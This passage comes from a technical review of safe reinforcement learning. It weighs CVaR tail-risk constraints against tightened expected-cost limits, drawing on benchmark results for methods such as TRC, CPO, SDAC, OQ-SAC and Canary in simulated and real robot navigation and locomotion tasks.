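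For the point task, Kim and Oh also plotted the results at each limit separately, showing each method's final return against its total violations during training. They found TRC closest to the upper-left corner, where returns are high and violations few, and its results varied little between seeds. This plot is the study's best evidence that TRC beat CPO at lower limits, because it doesn't depend on which limit they reported as best.

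But total violations during training measure average safety, and they include the unsafe early stages when every agent is still learning. As with the PPO-CVaR result, a better position on this plot could come from easier optimisation rather than the tail constraint.

### Why the other CVaR methods did badly

CPPO and PG-CVaR, an older policy-gradient method by Chow and colleagues, had the same CVaR limit as TRC but scored below CPO on both tasks where they ran. On the point task, CPPO had almost as many violations as CPO (19 versus 20), but its reported CVaR was 124, compared with 58 for CPO. CPPO therefore had the heavier tail at a similar mean, even though it constrained CVaR. Kim and Oh attribute these results to noisy CVaR estimates from a few sampled episodes, which made training unstable.

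WCSAC estimates CVaR with learned critics, but it still had trouble on the point and car tasks. Kim and Oh attribute this to serious violations early in training, which raised its multiplier so quickly that the agent became too cautious to earn much reward. On doggo, where the separate controller made the task easier, WCSAC scored nearly as well as TRC and had fewer violations.

The reported CVaRs should be read with caution because they come from the bell-curve formula instead of the worst episodes. On the car task, WCSAC averaged 3 violations and had a reported CVaR of 67, but a real CVaR at α = 0.125 can't exceed eight times the mean, or about 24. A few extreme episodes inflate the standard deviation, and the formula then treats that spread as if it applied to the whole distribution. CPPO's heavier tail on the point task is still credible, since its violations varied far more than CPO's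 at the same mean, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

TRC's results also depended on how it estimated advantages. Kim and Oh normally combined observed costs with the critics' predictions. When they used observed costs alone, the score stayed about the same but violations rose. When they relied on the critics' predictions after a single step, TRC had its lowest score. How a method estimates its constraint can evidently matter as much as which constraint it uses.

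### Ten episodes on a real robot

Kim and Oh also trained agents to steer a Jackal, a wheeled robot made by Clearpath, between obstacles and walls. They trained the policies in simulation, then ran them on the real robot without further learning. Hitting an obstacle ended the episode and added a cost equal to the number of steps remaining, so earlier crashes added more cost. A CVaR constraint should be most useful in a task like this, where failures are rare and severe.

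| Method | Return | Violations per 1,000 steps (CVaR) | Crashes in 10 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.5 | 4 (24) | 0 |
| CPO | 3.2 | 276 (704) | 4 |
| WCSAC | −0.6 | 0 (0) | 0 |

WCSAC avoided crashes but earned no reward, like the parked robot in the earlier example. TRC was the only method that was both safe and useful.

The difference between TRC and CPO is probably real. If their policies were equally likely to crash, the chance that all four crashes would be CPO's is only about 4%. Ten episodes are still weak evidence of how safe TRC is, since a policy with a 10% chance of crashing in each episode has a 35% chance of completing ten without a crash.

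The test is also a poor comparison with a tightened limit. On the real robot, CPO's violation rate was 11 times its loosest training limit, so the policy exceeded its limit outside the simulator whichever one it was trained with. TRC may have done better because it left more room for error, and a CPO policy that actually had a mean of 4 in simulation might have done better too.

### The same algorithm with and without the tail

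As with WCSAC, setting α = 1 turns TRC into a mean-cost method, so an experiment can compare CVaR and mean-cost constraints without changing anything else in the algorithm.

Kim and Oh ran this comparison in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, which adapts TRC to reuse stored experience. They trained this off-policy version at α = 0.125 (CVaR) and α = 1 (mean cost), both with a limit of 0.025. The two had similar scores, though the mean-cost version scored higher on half-cheetah, a simulated running task. The CVaR version had fewer total violations on three of the five tasks.

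This effect is surprisingly small, since a stricter constraint should reduce violations on all five tasks. Early training may hide some of the difference, because both versions take the same kind of recovery steps until they meet their limits. The much larger gap between TRC and CPO in the original study did not clearly reappear when the algorithm stayed fixed. Kim and Oh did not run the α = 1 version with a lower limit.

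In 2023, Kim, Lee and Oh introduced the safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC), another off-policy relative of TRC. SDAC also constrains the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, but it gets both from distributional critics. The multiple is 1.27 at α = 0.25, 0.80 at α = 0.5 and zero at α = 1. Kim and colleagues tested all three settings on four Safety Gym tasks, with five seeds each and a limit of 0.025. In two tasks the robot drives to goals, and in the other two it presses a series of buttons while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles.

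With α = 1, SDAC's average cost settled close to the limit on three tasks and exceeded it on the fourth, in which a car robot had to press buttons. With α = 0.25, SDAC met the limit on all four tasks and had 1.78 times fewer total violations than the second-best algorithm. Its returns ranked in the middle or higher, and were the highest on the car button task.

SDAC would suit a test of tightening because its mean-cost version usually met its limit. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 10 under every policy, a CVaR limit of 25 at α = 0.25 would be the same as a mean-cost limit of 12.3. Running SDAC at α = 1 with limits around 12.3 would show whether the standard deviation term does more than tighten the limit. Kim and colleagues used only one limit for the Safety Gym tasks, so their results can't show whether the CVaR constraint made the policy steadier or just more cautious.

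SDAC's other components also had large effects. On the point goal task, Kim and colleagues kept the distributional critics but went back to TRC's way of estimating policy changes. The score was similar, but the average cost settled above the limit. When they removed the distributional critics instead, the cost fell quickly, but that variant scored lowest.

WCSAC had almost the same average cost at α = 0.25 as at α = 1. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the state-by-state averaging of CVaR described earlier. A designer who lowers α should therefore check that the agent's behaviour changes.

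Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint in TRC and SDAC may reduce uncertainty rather than risk. Suppose a policy has a cost of 24 in half of its episodes and zero in the rest. Its mean and standard deviation are both 12, so at α = 0.125 the formula gives 31.8, which exceeds a limit of 25. A policy with a cost of 25 in every episode meets that limit, even though its cost is always higher. A true CVaR constraint would permit both policies, but Kim and colleagues were wary of using one because the extra threshold variable had made training unstable in the earlier TRC experiments.

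In a later paper from the same laboratory, *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024) point out that risk measures are nonlinear, which makes it hard to guarantee that training will converge on the best policy. They propose a different algorithm, which uses two-level optimisation, to deal with this. The nonlinearity matters when comparing TRC with CPO, because TRC can fall short of the best policy its constraint allows even when its estimates are accurate.

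### More recent trust-region comparisons

Tangri and Calliess ran the largest recent comparison of trust-region methods, with 30 seeds on each of three tasks. They compared CPO with CVaR-CPO, CPPO and their own method, Canary, aiming for at most 2% of episodes to exceed a cost limit. One task, EcoAnt, is a running task where the cost is the energy the robot uses. The other two, PointGoal and IcyLake, are the navigation tasks described earlier, rewritten to run faster. All figures are averages over the second half of training.

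| Task and cost limit | Method | Episodes over the limit | Seeds meeting the 2% target | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt, 150 | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal, 100 | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake, 5.5 | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
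| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.00 |
| | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

Tangri and Calliess gave each episode a cost of 1 if it exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise, and required CPO to keep the average at or below 0.02, instead of using an ordinary mean-cost limit. This version of CPO already constrains how often episodes exceed the limit, but not by how much.

The results support Kim and Oh's finding that a CVaR constraint works better in a trust-region method than in CPPO. CVaR-CPO had fewer episodes over the limit than CPPO on all three tasks. The comparison with CPO is less clear. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO's share of episodes over the limit was a quarter of CPO's, but its return was only about half as high. On EcoAnt, CPO had a higher return and fewer episodes over the limit.

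CPO missed its 2% target on every task, by a factor of three on PointGoal. The obvious remedy is to train it with a stricter target, such as 0.5%, and measure how much return it keeps. Tangri and Calliess did not do this, nor did Hou and colleagues or Gao and colleagues in their recent studies. None of the three studies repeats even the range of limits that Kim and Oh tried.

Canary is useful for judging TRC because the two methods constrain nearly the same thing. With tail mass ε and cost limit ℓ, Canary's condition can be written as

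$$\mu+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1}\;\sigma\le \ell,$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the episode cost. TRC's condition has the same form with a smaller multiple of σ. At a tail mass of 0.02, Canary uses 7 standard deviations and the bell-curve formula uses 2.4. The larger number comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation, so a policy that meets Canary's condition also meets the CVaR limit.

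The extra margin greatly reduces return, as the EcoAnt results show, but a bell curve can be badly wrong this far into the tail. For Canary's policies, it would underestimate violation rates by a factor of about two million on EcoAnt and 30,000 on PointGoal. TRC's tail mass of 0.125 is much less extreme. There, the worst-case bound on CVaR is 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.65 for a bell curve. Under the worst-case bound, TRC's CVaR on doggo could be as high as 28 instead of the reported 19, which would put it slightly over the limit.

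## Can Lagrangian methods with lower cost targets control the worst episodes?

Kim and Oh lowered CPO's cost limit but chose its best result using a score that poorly reflects the worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming came closer to what a designer would do by training Lagrangian methods with lower mean-cost limits and judging each finished policy by its CVaR. The budget was 25 and α was 0.1. They ran each policy for 100 evaluation episodes, with the agent always taking its mean action instead of sampling one.

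### Three limits and one seed

Tetteh and Fleming tested SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on two running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with limits of 25, 10 and 5 and one random seed. For each method and task, they reported the tail-safe policy with the highest return. The table also shows WCSAC, OQ-SAC (their own CVaR method), and a version of OQ-SAC that penalises the mean.

| Method | HalfCheetah return | Hopper return | Seeds |
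|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian, lower limits | 1,693 (d' = 10) | 1,000 (d' = 5) | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, lower limits | none tail-safe | 1,319 (d' = 5) | 1 |
| OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 877 | 3 |
| OQ-SAC with a mean penalty | 2,948 | 1,246 | 3 |
| WCSAC | 2,756 | 1,016 (CVaR 180, not tail-safe) | 3 |

Every run lasted a million steps, except that OQ-SAC had only half a million on HalfCheetah.

In three of the four cases, a Lagrangian method produced a tail-safe policy without estimating the tail of the cost distribution. None of the limits was low enough to guarantee tail safety, so the outcome depended on how these robots' costs were distributed.

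The CVaR methods did far better on HalfCheetah, while on Hopper PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 5 got 50% more reward than OQ-SAC, but one seed is too few to trust either gap. In the main comparison, where the limit was 25 and each method had three seeds, SAC-Lagrangian's CVaR on Hopper averaged 97 with a standard deviation of 137. Two of the three values must have been close to zero and the third about 290 to produce those figures, so two seeds were tail-safe without any tightening. On HalfCheetah the average was 597 and the standard deviation 425. Since no episode can cost more than 1,000, one seed must have been near zero and the other two at roughly 800 to 1,000. A tail-safe run at a limit of 10 or 5 may therefore be due as much to the seed as to the limit.

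The return of 1,693 on HalfCheetah is also unusually low for mean-cost training. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms*, which gives benchmark results from the library that supplied the Lagrangian baselines, reports a return of 2,834 for SAC-Lagrangian after a million steps with the ordinary cost limit of 25. That return is within about 1% of OQ-SAC's, and the mean cost was zero, so the CVaR was zero too.

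### What OQ-SAC does

OQ-SAC, short for optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC, is an off-policy method with three cost critics. Each critic predicts 16 percentiles of future cost, and the policy's penalty averages the top four. The penalty therefore targets the worst quarter of predicted outcomes, although the evaluation uses the worst tenth of episodes. A quarter of each critic training batch comes from the highest-cost tenth of stored steps, so the critics train on rare costs more often.

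The "optimistic" part of OQ-SAC is its exploration method, which is adapted from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025). McCarthy and colleagues motivate their method with a small maze, where the choice resembles the earlier one between policies A and B. A short path to the goal usually costs little but occasionally costs far more than the limit, while a longer path always has the same acceptable cost. A CVaR agent should take the long path, but WCSAC took neither and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long path and therefore didn't explore it enough to correct the estimate. Their method uses the disagreement between critics to push exploration towards actions that might turn out more rewarding and less costly than expected.

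The problem they describe would count against CVaR methods in general, because a stricter constraint can stop an agent from finding the policy the constraint was supposed to select. But the problem doesn't seem to have mattered much in the running tasks. When Tetteh and Fleming removed the exploration shift from OQ-SAC, every seed stayed tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, with returns of 2,908 and 1,162.

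OQ-SAC doesn't actually have a cost limit during training. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, its policy maximises

$$Q_R(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.25}(s,a),$$

where Q_R is the predicted return and λ is a fixed number chosen for each task. Tetteh and Fleming used 25 for HalfCheetah, 30 for Hopper, 20 for the other two running tasks and between 0.06 and 0.15 for navigation. The budget of 25 appears nowhere in this objective. OQ-SAC is therefore a CVaR penalty with a hand-picked weight, and someone has to find the weight by trial and error, which is the inconvenience that constraints are meant to remove. Their WCSAC also had a fixed λ, set to 5 on every running task, and the weaker penalty may be part of the reason it failed on Hopper.

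### Replacing the tail penalty with a mean penalty

The closest to a controlled test is a version of OQ-SAC with a mean penalty, which averages all 16 predicted percentiles instead of the top four and leaves everything else unchanged, including λ. Every seed remained tail-safe on both tasks. Compared with the CVaR penalty, average returns were slightly higher on HalfCheetah and 42% higher on Hopper.

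The mean-penalty version's higher returns are weak evidence that it performs better. On HalfCheetah, it trained for twice as long. On Hopper, the training lengths were equal, but returns varied so much between seeds that the gap of 369 is smaller than its standard error of about 480. The safety result is more informative because the mean penalty was enough even though, at the same λ, it is never stronger than a CVaR penalty.

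It was enough because the penalty for speeding in this task exceeds the extra reward. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, each step above a speed threshold incurs a cost of 1, and the threshold is half the top speed of a PPO agent trained without a constraint. For HalfCheetah the threshold is 3.21, and the reward per step is roughly the robot's speed minus a small penalty for effort. A robot that stays just under the threshold earns about 3.2 per step, while unconstrained SAC earns about 11.5, based on its return of about 11,500 per episode in OmniSafe's results. Speeding therefore adds around 8 per step, but the mean penalty with λ = 25 subtracts 25, so a well-trained agent incurs almost no cost.

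At that point all the predicted percentiles are close to zero, so averaging four of them gives nearly the same penalty as averaging 16. The two penalties can lead to different behaviour earlier in training, but they favour the same final policy. Tetteh and Fleming also tried seven values of λ for OQ-SAC on HalfCheetah, and several gave tail-safe policies with returns near 2,900, as one would expect if any large enough penalty works.

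In HalfCheetah, a mean-cost limit of 25 permits 25 fast steps in an average episode, which add about 25 × 8 = 200 to the return. Lowering the limit to zero would therefore lose only about 7% of the return available at 25, and a CVaR constraint can't recover more than that. This makes HalfCheetah a poor test of whether CVaR outperforms tightening, because a well-trained agent hardly needs to choose between reward and safety.

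### Fixed and adaptive multipliers

Tetteh and Fleming fixed the multiplier λ after an adaptive version did badly on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot. In that single run, the training return reached 2,715 after 688,000 steps, but the final policy's return was −628. With λ fixed at 20, the return averaged 2,656 across three seeds. Tetteh and Fleming don't claim that fixed multipliers are better in general.

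*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025), a much larger study, found that neither a fixed λ nor either of two rules that adjust λ during training was consistently best. It trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ on eight tasks, using ten seeds and 35 million steps per run, and chose a fixed λ from this sweep for each task and limit. It compared that choice with the usual adaptive rule, which accumulates violations, and with a controller that also reacts to the latest violation. On Ant, with a limit of 25, the ranking was the reverse of the smaller study's. The fixed λ gave an average return of −2,602, with enormous variation between seeds, while the usual adaptive rule gave 3,387 at a mean cost of 27.8.

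A fixed λ can't adjust when a run differs from the ones used to choose it. An adaptive λ can, but it depends on measured costs, which can be very noisy for a tail measure. Tetteh and Fleming tested one group of methods on navigation tasks in which λ is adjusted using the ten most recent training episodes. The versions that use empirical CVaR therefore adjust λ based on the largest of ten costs.

For a comparison with tightening, though, the choice between a fixed and an adaptive λ is partly a matter of convenience. Raising a fixed λ and lowering the limit of an adaptive one both make the agent more cautious, and sweeping either can trace out a range of returns and costs. Tetteh and Fleming compared the Lagrangian methods at three limits with OQ-SAC at a λ chosen for the task, so the two approaches didn't get the same tuning.

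### Why PPO-Lagrangian failed on HalfCheetah

PPO-Lagrangian produced no tail-safe policy on HalfCheetah at any of the three limits. In the main comparison, which limited mean cost to 25, its mean cost there was 548, more than twenty times the limit, and its CVaR was 581. The worst episodes were only 6% worse than the average one, so high costs were typical rather than confined to rare episodes.

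Lowering the limit from 25 to 5 would hardly affect a run like this. The agent is already so far over the limit that the violation, which drives λ up, would grow by only 4%, from 523 to 543.

The return suggests that the agent was also much closer to safety than its cost implies. The return averaged 3,146 over 1,000 steps, so the robot's typical speed was near the threshold of 3.21, which it exceeded on about 55% of steps. Slowing down slightly might have removed most of the cost. The evaluation method is one possible cause of the violations, because an agent that stays under the threshold when it samples its actions could end up just over it when it always takes the average action. Tetteh and Fleming don't test this.

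Longer runs of PPO-Lagrangian give quite different results. The table shows return and mean cost under a cost limit of 25 in three sets of experiments, including OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* benchmark.

| Task | Tetteh and Fleming, 1 million steps | OmniSafe, 10 million | Spoor and colleagues, 35 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,146 / 548 | 2,946 / 3.4 | 2,746 / 22.3 |
| Hopper | 517 / 7.5 | 962 / 14.0 | 1,683 / 24.5 |
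| Ant | 171 / 4.1 | 3,262 / 12.1 | 3,387 / 27.8 |
| Walker2d | 551 / 52 | 2,982 / 13.5 | 3,128 / 22.6 |
| PointGoal1 | 10.2 / 55 | 13.0 / 25.8 | 22.8 / 25.5 |

The studies differ in network size and other settings as well as training length. After a million steps, PPO-Lagrangian had barely learned to run on Ant and was far over its cost limit on three of the five tasks. After 35 million steps, its mean cost was close to the limit on every task. The HalfCheetah failure therefore looks like a training failure, and it is very weak evidence about whether a mean-cost constraint is the wrong kind of constraint.

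The longer runs also nearly settle the HalfCheetah case without a tightened cost limit. A mean cost of 3.4 keeps CVaR below about 34 whatever the distribution. FOCOPS, another on-policy method with a mean-cost limit, did slightly better in the OmniSafe benchmark, with a return of 2,965 and a mean cost of 2.4. Its CVaR can't have averaged more than 24, so it was tail-safe on average, with a return slightly above OQ-SAC's.

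In the shorter study, SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on every seed on two tasks, Ant and Walker2d, even with the ordinary cost limit of 25. Its mean costs were 2.9 and 1.6. OQ-SAC was tail-safe on only four of five Walker2d seeds. Ant was the only one of the four running tasks on which both methods were tail-safe on every seed, and SAC-Lagrangian had the higher return there, 2,909 against 2,656.

### Navigation

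None of these results carried over to navigation. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard methods that constrain mean cost on three navigation tasks, and CVaR ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. On PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS all had returns above 25, with mean costs of about 50 and CVaRs of 110 to 134. PPO-Lagrangian had a lower return and a CVaR of 229. On PointGoal2, which has more hazards, and PointButton1, where the robot has to press buttons, CVaR was between 246 and 455.

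Only CPO met the mean-cost limit, and it earned almost nothing. For the other methods, the first problem was again that they exceeded an ordinary limit of 25, so their results can't show what a lower limit would do if training enforced it. Tetteh and Fleming didn't try lower mean-cost limits on navigation tasks. They tried stronger kinds of constraint instead, in 38 runs with one seed each:

- Thirteen runs used a critic that predicts whether the agent can still avoid a violation. Some of them pursued reward only where the prediction was favourable.
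- Four runs gave the agent its remaining budget, as described earlier.
- Twelve runs set λ from the tail of recent episode costs, some with CVaR and some with the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
- Nine runs used a critic with 32 predicted percentiles and penalised the CVaR at each state.

None of the 17 fully evaluated PointGoal1 policies, including one trained without a constraint, was tail-safe. As the penalties grew stronger, return fell towards zero, but CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the two tail-based groups had returns near zero and CVaRs between 200 and 420. OQ-SAC did no better on four navigation tasks, with CVaRs from 204 to 468.

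This counts against CVaR methods as well as mean-cost ones, but it doesn't show that the tasks are impossible. Agents with returns near zero and CVaRs above 130 gave up reward without becoming safe, and did much worse than a parked robot. This suggests a problem with learning.

Some methods in the OmniSafe benchmark end an episode once it has used up its cost budget, and their results suggest that much better policies exist. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *OmniSafe* that this is why several of these methods report a cost of exactly 25. Ending episodes this way caps the cost of each one at about 25, so it caps CVaR there too. PPO trained this way had a return of 16.0 on PointGoal1, compared with 13.0 for PPO-Lagrangian, and 6.1 on PointGoal2, compared with 2.0. A policy without early termination could do nearly the same on PointGoal1 by driving until it had used most of its budget,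 then leaving the hazard and staying still. The agents that were given their remaining budget had the information to do this but didn't learn to.

When stopping is harmless, an off switch is simpler than either a CVaR constraint or a lower expected-cost limit. It isn't a general solution, because a robot that stops inside a hazard may keep doing harm that the benchmark no longer counts.

### When is the tail controllable?

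Tetteh and Fleming examine individual episodes to explain the contrast, and suggest that a method can control the tail while keeping its return when safe episodes are both frequent and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, all 200 of the OQ-SAC episodes they analyzed were within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On Walker2d, 99.5% were within budget. Safe episodes on PointGoal2 had almost no return, and on PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high-return.

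The account fits the eight tasks, but part of it follows from the definition of a tail-safe policy. If the ten worst of 100 episodes have an average cost of at most 25, at least one of those ten has a cost of 25 or less, and so do the other 90. Every tail-safe policy therefore stays within budget in at least 91 of 100 episodes, and it can only have a high average return if most of those episodes are rewarding. The pattern also describes policies after training, so a designer can't use it to predict whether a better algorithm would find safe and rewarding episodes in the same task.

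Tetteh and Fleming tested the account more directly in a small study of PointGoal1. They trained OQ-SAC with different numbers of hazards, using one seed and keeping λ at 0.06.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
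| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

With one hazard, safe episodes were frequent and had high rewards, but the policy wasn't tail-safe because its ten unsafe episodes had an average cost of 40.9, about 16 over the limit. The share of safe episodes also doesn't reliably indicate how high costs are in the tail. It was almost the same with four hazards as with sixteen, but CVaR was nearly five times as high with sixteen.

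The result for two hazards is stranger, with the largest share of safe episodes but a higher CVaR than the result for four. The agent earned no reward, even in its safe episodes, so the run probably failed. Six episodes exceeded the budget, and for CVaR to reach 116, their average cost must have been at least 177. A robot that makes no progress and occasionally gets stuck in a hazard would produce figures like these.

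What the account leaves out is how bad the unsafe episodes are. Suppose a share p of episodes, no more than a tenth, exceed the budget at an average cost of U, and the rest cost nothing. Then CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10pU, and the policy is tail-safe only if

$$pU\le 2.5.$$

Under the same expected-cost limit, a policy can have one unsafe episode in every 20 if each has a cost of 50, but only about one in 70 if each has a cost of 177. To judge whether the tail is controllable, a designer needs to know both the frequency and the cost of unsafe episodes, as well as the return.

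The hazard counts also don't show how much safer each policy could have been. Since λ stayed at 0.06 and the budget wasn't part of the training objective, nothing pushed the agent towards a CVaR of 25. With one hazard, a slightly larger λ or a mean-cost method with a lower limit might well have been enough to reach it.

### Whether lower limits would help PPO in navigation

PPO-Lagrangian can meet a lower cost limit in navigation tasks if it trains for long enough. When Spoor and colleagues lowered the limit from 25 to 10, its mean cost fell from 25.5 to 9.1 on PointGoal1 and from 19.9 to 9.6 on PointCircle1, where the robot earns reward by driving in a circle. The return fell from 22.8 to 6.6 on PointGoal1 but didn't fall on PointCircle1 (41.8 and 42.4).

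Tightening the expected-cost limit looks like an easy choice on PointCircle1, as it does on HalfCheetah. A CVaR constraint could be more useful on PointGoal1, where tightening the limit until the mean cost is 9 already loses most of the return. A policy with a higher mean cost but less variation between episodes could in principle keep the worst episodes safe and earn more. No CVaR method in the study by Tetteh and Fleming found such a policy, but most of those methods were off-policy, so the result is weak evidence about how PPO with a CVaR constraint would perform.

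Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with stricter limits than they need, because individual runs often exceed a limit that the runs meet on average. They report only mean costs. Running their trained PointGoal1 policies for a few hundred more episodes each and recording every episode's cost would show how far CVaR falls when PPO-Lagrangian is trained with a lower limit.

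## What does each approach cost in data, tuning and return?

At α = 0.1, a batch of 20 episodes contains two tail episodes. A CVaR method must use those two to estimate how far the policy is over its limit and which actions to change, while a mean-cost method can use all 20. Luo and Delage tested CVaR methods with batches of this size.

If costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the average of 20 episodes is typically off by about 2.2, and the average of the two worst is off by about 4. The two worst episodes also average about 1.2 less than the true CVaR, because a small batch tends to miss the most extreme costs. The updates to the multiplier λ are therefore based on a slightly underestimated violation.

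Larger batches reduce both errors but allow fewer updates. With 1,000-step episodes, a run of ten million steps allows 500 batches of 20 episodes. Batches of 100 episodes would each contain ten tail episodes but allow only 100 updates.

### How noise grows as the tail shrinks

Tangri and Calliess measure this noise by its relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. At a relative variance of 1, the typical error is as large as the true value.

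A simple case shows where their result comes from. Suppose each episode contributes an amount x to the estimate with probability q, and nothing otherwise. The contribution has a mean of qx and a variance of q(1 − q)x², so the average over N episodes has a relative variance of

$$\frac{q(1-q)x^2/N}{(qx)^2}=\frac{1-q}{qN}.$$

Differences in the size of contributions only add noise. Tangri and Calliess prove that the relative variance of a constraint's gradient is never below this value. They also show that the relative variance grows in proportion to 1/(qN) if the contributions don't vary too widely.

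Only episodes with costs above the threshold η contribute to a CVaR gradient, so q = α and the rate is 1/(αN). Every episode with any cost contributes to a mean-cost gradient. If f is the share of such episodes, the rate is 1/(fN), which doesn't depend on α. With 20 episodes, the typical error in a CVaR gradient is at least 67% of the gradient's size at α = 0.1 and at least 157% at α = 0.02. For a mean-cost gradient, it is at least 22% if half of the episodes have some cost.

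These minimums apply to estimates built from whole episodes, without critics. Tangri and Calliess also measured the noise on IcyLake with critics. The noise still rose as the tail shrank for CVaR-CPO and for the version of CPO that limits how often episodes exceed the cost limit, but it stayed flat for Canary, which uses the mean and variance of all episode costs. They didn't measure an ordinary mean-cost constraint, but in theory it has the same rate as Canary.

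### When the mean loses its advantage

The two rates are equal when costs are rare. If only 5% of episodes have any cost, the worst 10% include all of them, so η is zero and both gradients use the same episodes. Tangri and Calliess find that the advantage disappears whenever f is at or below the tail mass. In that case CVaR equals the mean cost divided by α, so a designer can enforce the same constraint with a mean-cost limit of αd and doesn't need CVaR.

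The mean can also lose most of its advantage when every episode has some cost. Suppose a policy has a cost of 1 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest. The costly episodes account for most of the mean, so its relative variance is 7.4/N, compared with 9/N for the excess over η = 1. The rates suggest a tenfold advantage at α = 0.1 because all episodes contribute to the mean, but the proof puts the variation between episodes into a constant. That constant is likely to be large when the concern is rare disasters.

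A CVaR gradient can also vanish. If a robot crashes in 30% of episodes and every crash costs 100, the worst tenth of episodes all cost 100. None of them exceeds the threshold, so none gets any weight. Cutting the crash rate to 20% would lower the mean from 30 to 20 but leave CVaR at 100. Luo and Delage blame a flat tail like this for the failure of an ordinary CVaR gradient in their small maze task. For crash-like costs, it may be better to start training with a mean-cost constraint and switch to CVaR once the crash rate falls below α.

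### Did the noise affect trained agents?

In the 30-seed comparison described earlier, both CPPO and CVaR-CPO often missed the target of letting at most 2% of episodes exceed the cost limit. Tangri and Calliess also measured how much each policy's violation rate varied in the second half of training, after subtracting the variation due to finite samples. The table gives this as a standard deviation in percentage points.

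| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, limiting the share of violations | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| CPPO | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| CVaR-CPO | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Canary | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

On EcoAnt, where the cost is energy and is nonzero in almost every episode, both CVaR methods fluctuated at least ten times as much as Canary. In theory, the gap should be largest in this situation. But CPO was also steady on EcoAnt, even though its constraint uses only the few episodes over the limit, so the rates explain only part of the pattern.

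A designer has to allow for fluctuation in the violation rate. If the rate moves by 2 percentage points and the target is 2%, the average has to be close to zero for the policy to stay within the target. CPPO's results also differed widely between seeds. On PointGoal, its violation rate had a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for CVaR-CPO, so one or two CPPO runs would be weak evidence of how the next one would perform.

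None of the methods had an ordinary mean-cost limit, tightened or not, so the experiments don't show whether the lower noise of a mean estimate leads to safer policies. Low noise can come with low return, as it did for Canary, which was the steadiest method on every task but had the lowest return on PointGoal and IcyLake. In a separate sweep on IcyLake, Canary's violation rates settled at between a quarter and half of the target, so a designer might have to loosen the target to recover return.

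### Saving data with a bell curve

TRC avoids relying on two episodes by estimating CVaR from the mean and standard deviation of all costs. If costs are normally distributed, this method needs about two-thirds as many episodes as averaging the tail at α = 0.1, and about a third as many at α = 0.02.

If episode costs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, more data can't correct the error in the Gaussian formula for CVaR. A policy that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of 20 and nothing otherwise has a mean cost of 5 and a standard deviation of about 22. At α = 0.1, the formula gives 43 and the true CVaR is 50. At α = 0.02, it gives 58 and the true CVaR is 100. The formula is therefore less accurate at the smaller α, where it also saves more data.

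The error was much larger for Canary's policies, but their cost limit was typically five or six standard deviations above the mean, and few designers need a bell curve to be accurate that far out. At α = 0.1 the error should be far smaller, though it could still affect whether a policy near the budget is tail-safe.

### Learning from the other 18 episodes

Several recent methods are designed to learn more from each batch without assuming a particular distribution. CVaR is the average of the percentiles in the tail, so Luo and Delage replace part of the CVaR objective with these percentiles without changing the goal. A critic can learn percentiles one step at a time from every episode. For each episode, the algorithm picks a tail percentile at random and updates it at every step by comparing the rewards so far with the critic's predictions. Every episode then contributes to the policy update.

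The experiments used ten seeds on three small tasks. In the maze, a short path crosses a square with a very unpredictable reward, and a longer path avoids it. The new method quickly learned to take the longer path, while the ordinary CVaR gradient never learned a reasonable policy. In a lunar landing task where one side of the ground gave unpredictable rewards, only the new method learned to land on the other side almost every time.

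Luo and Delage also compared their method with return capping, which Mead and colleagues proposed in 2025. Return capping stops counting reward once an episode's total passes a threshold, so the agent gains nothing by improving episodes that already exceed it. It also learns from every episode, but it requires knowing a percentile of the best policy's returns in advance. Return capping earned high returns in the maze but found the safer path on only some seeds.

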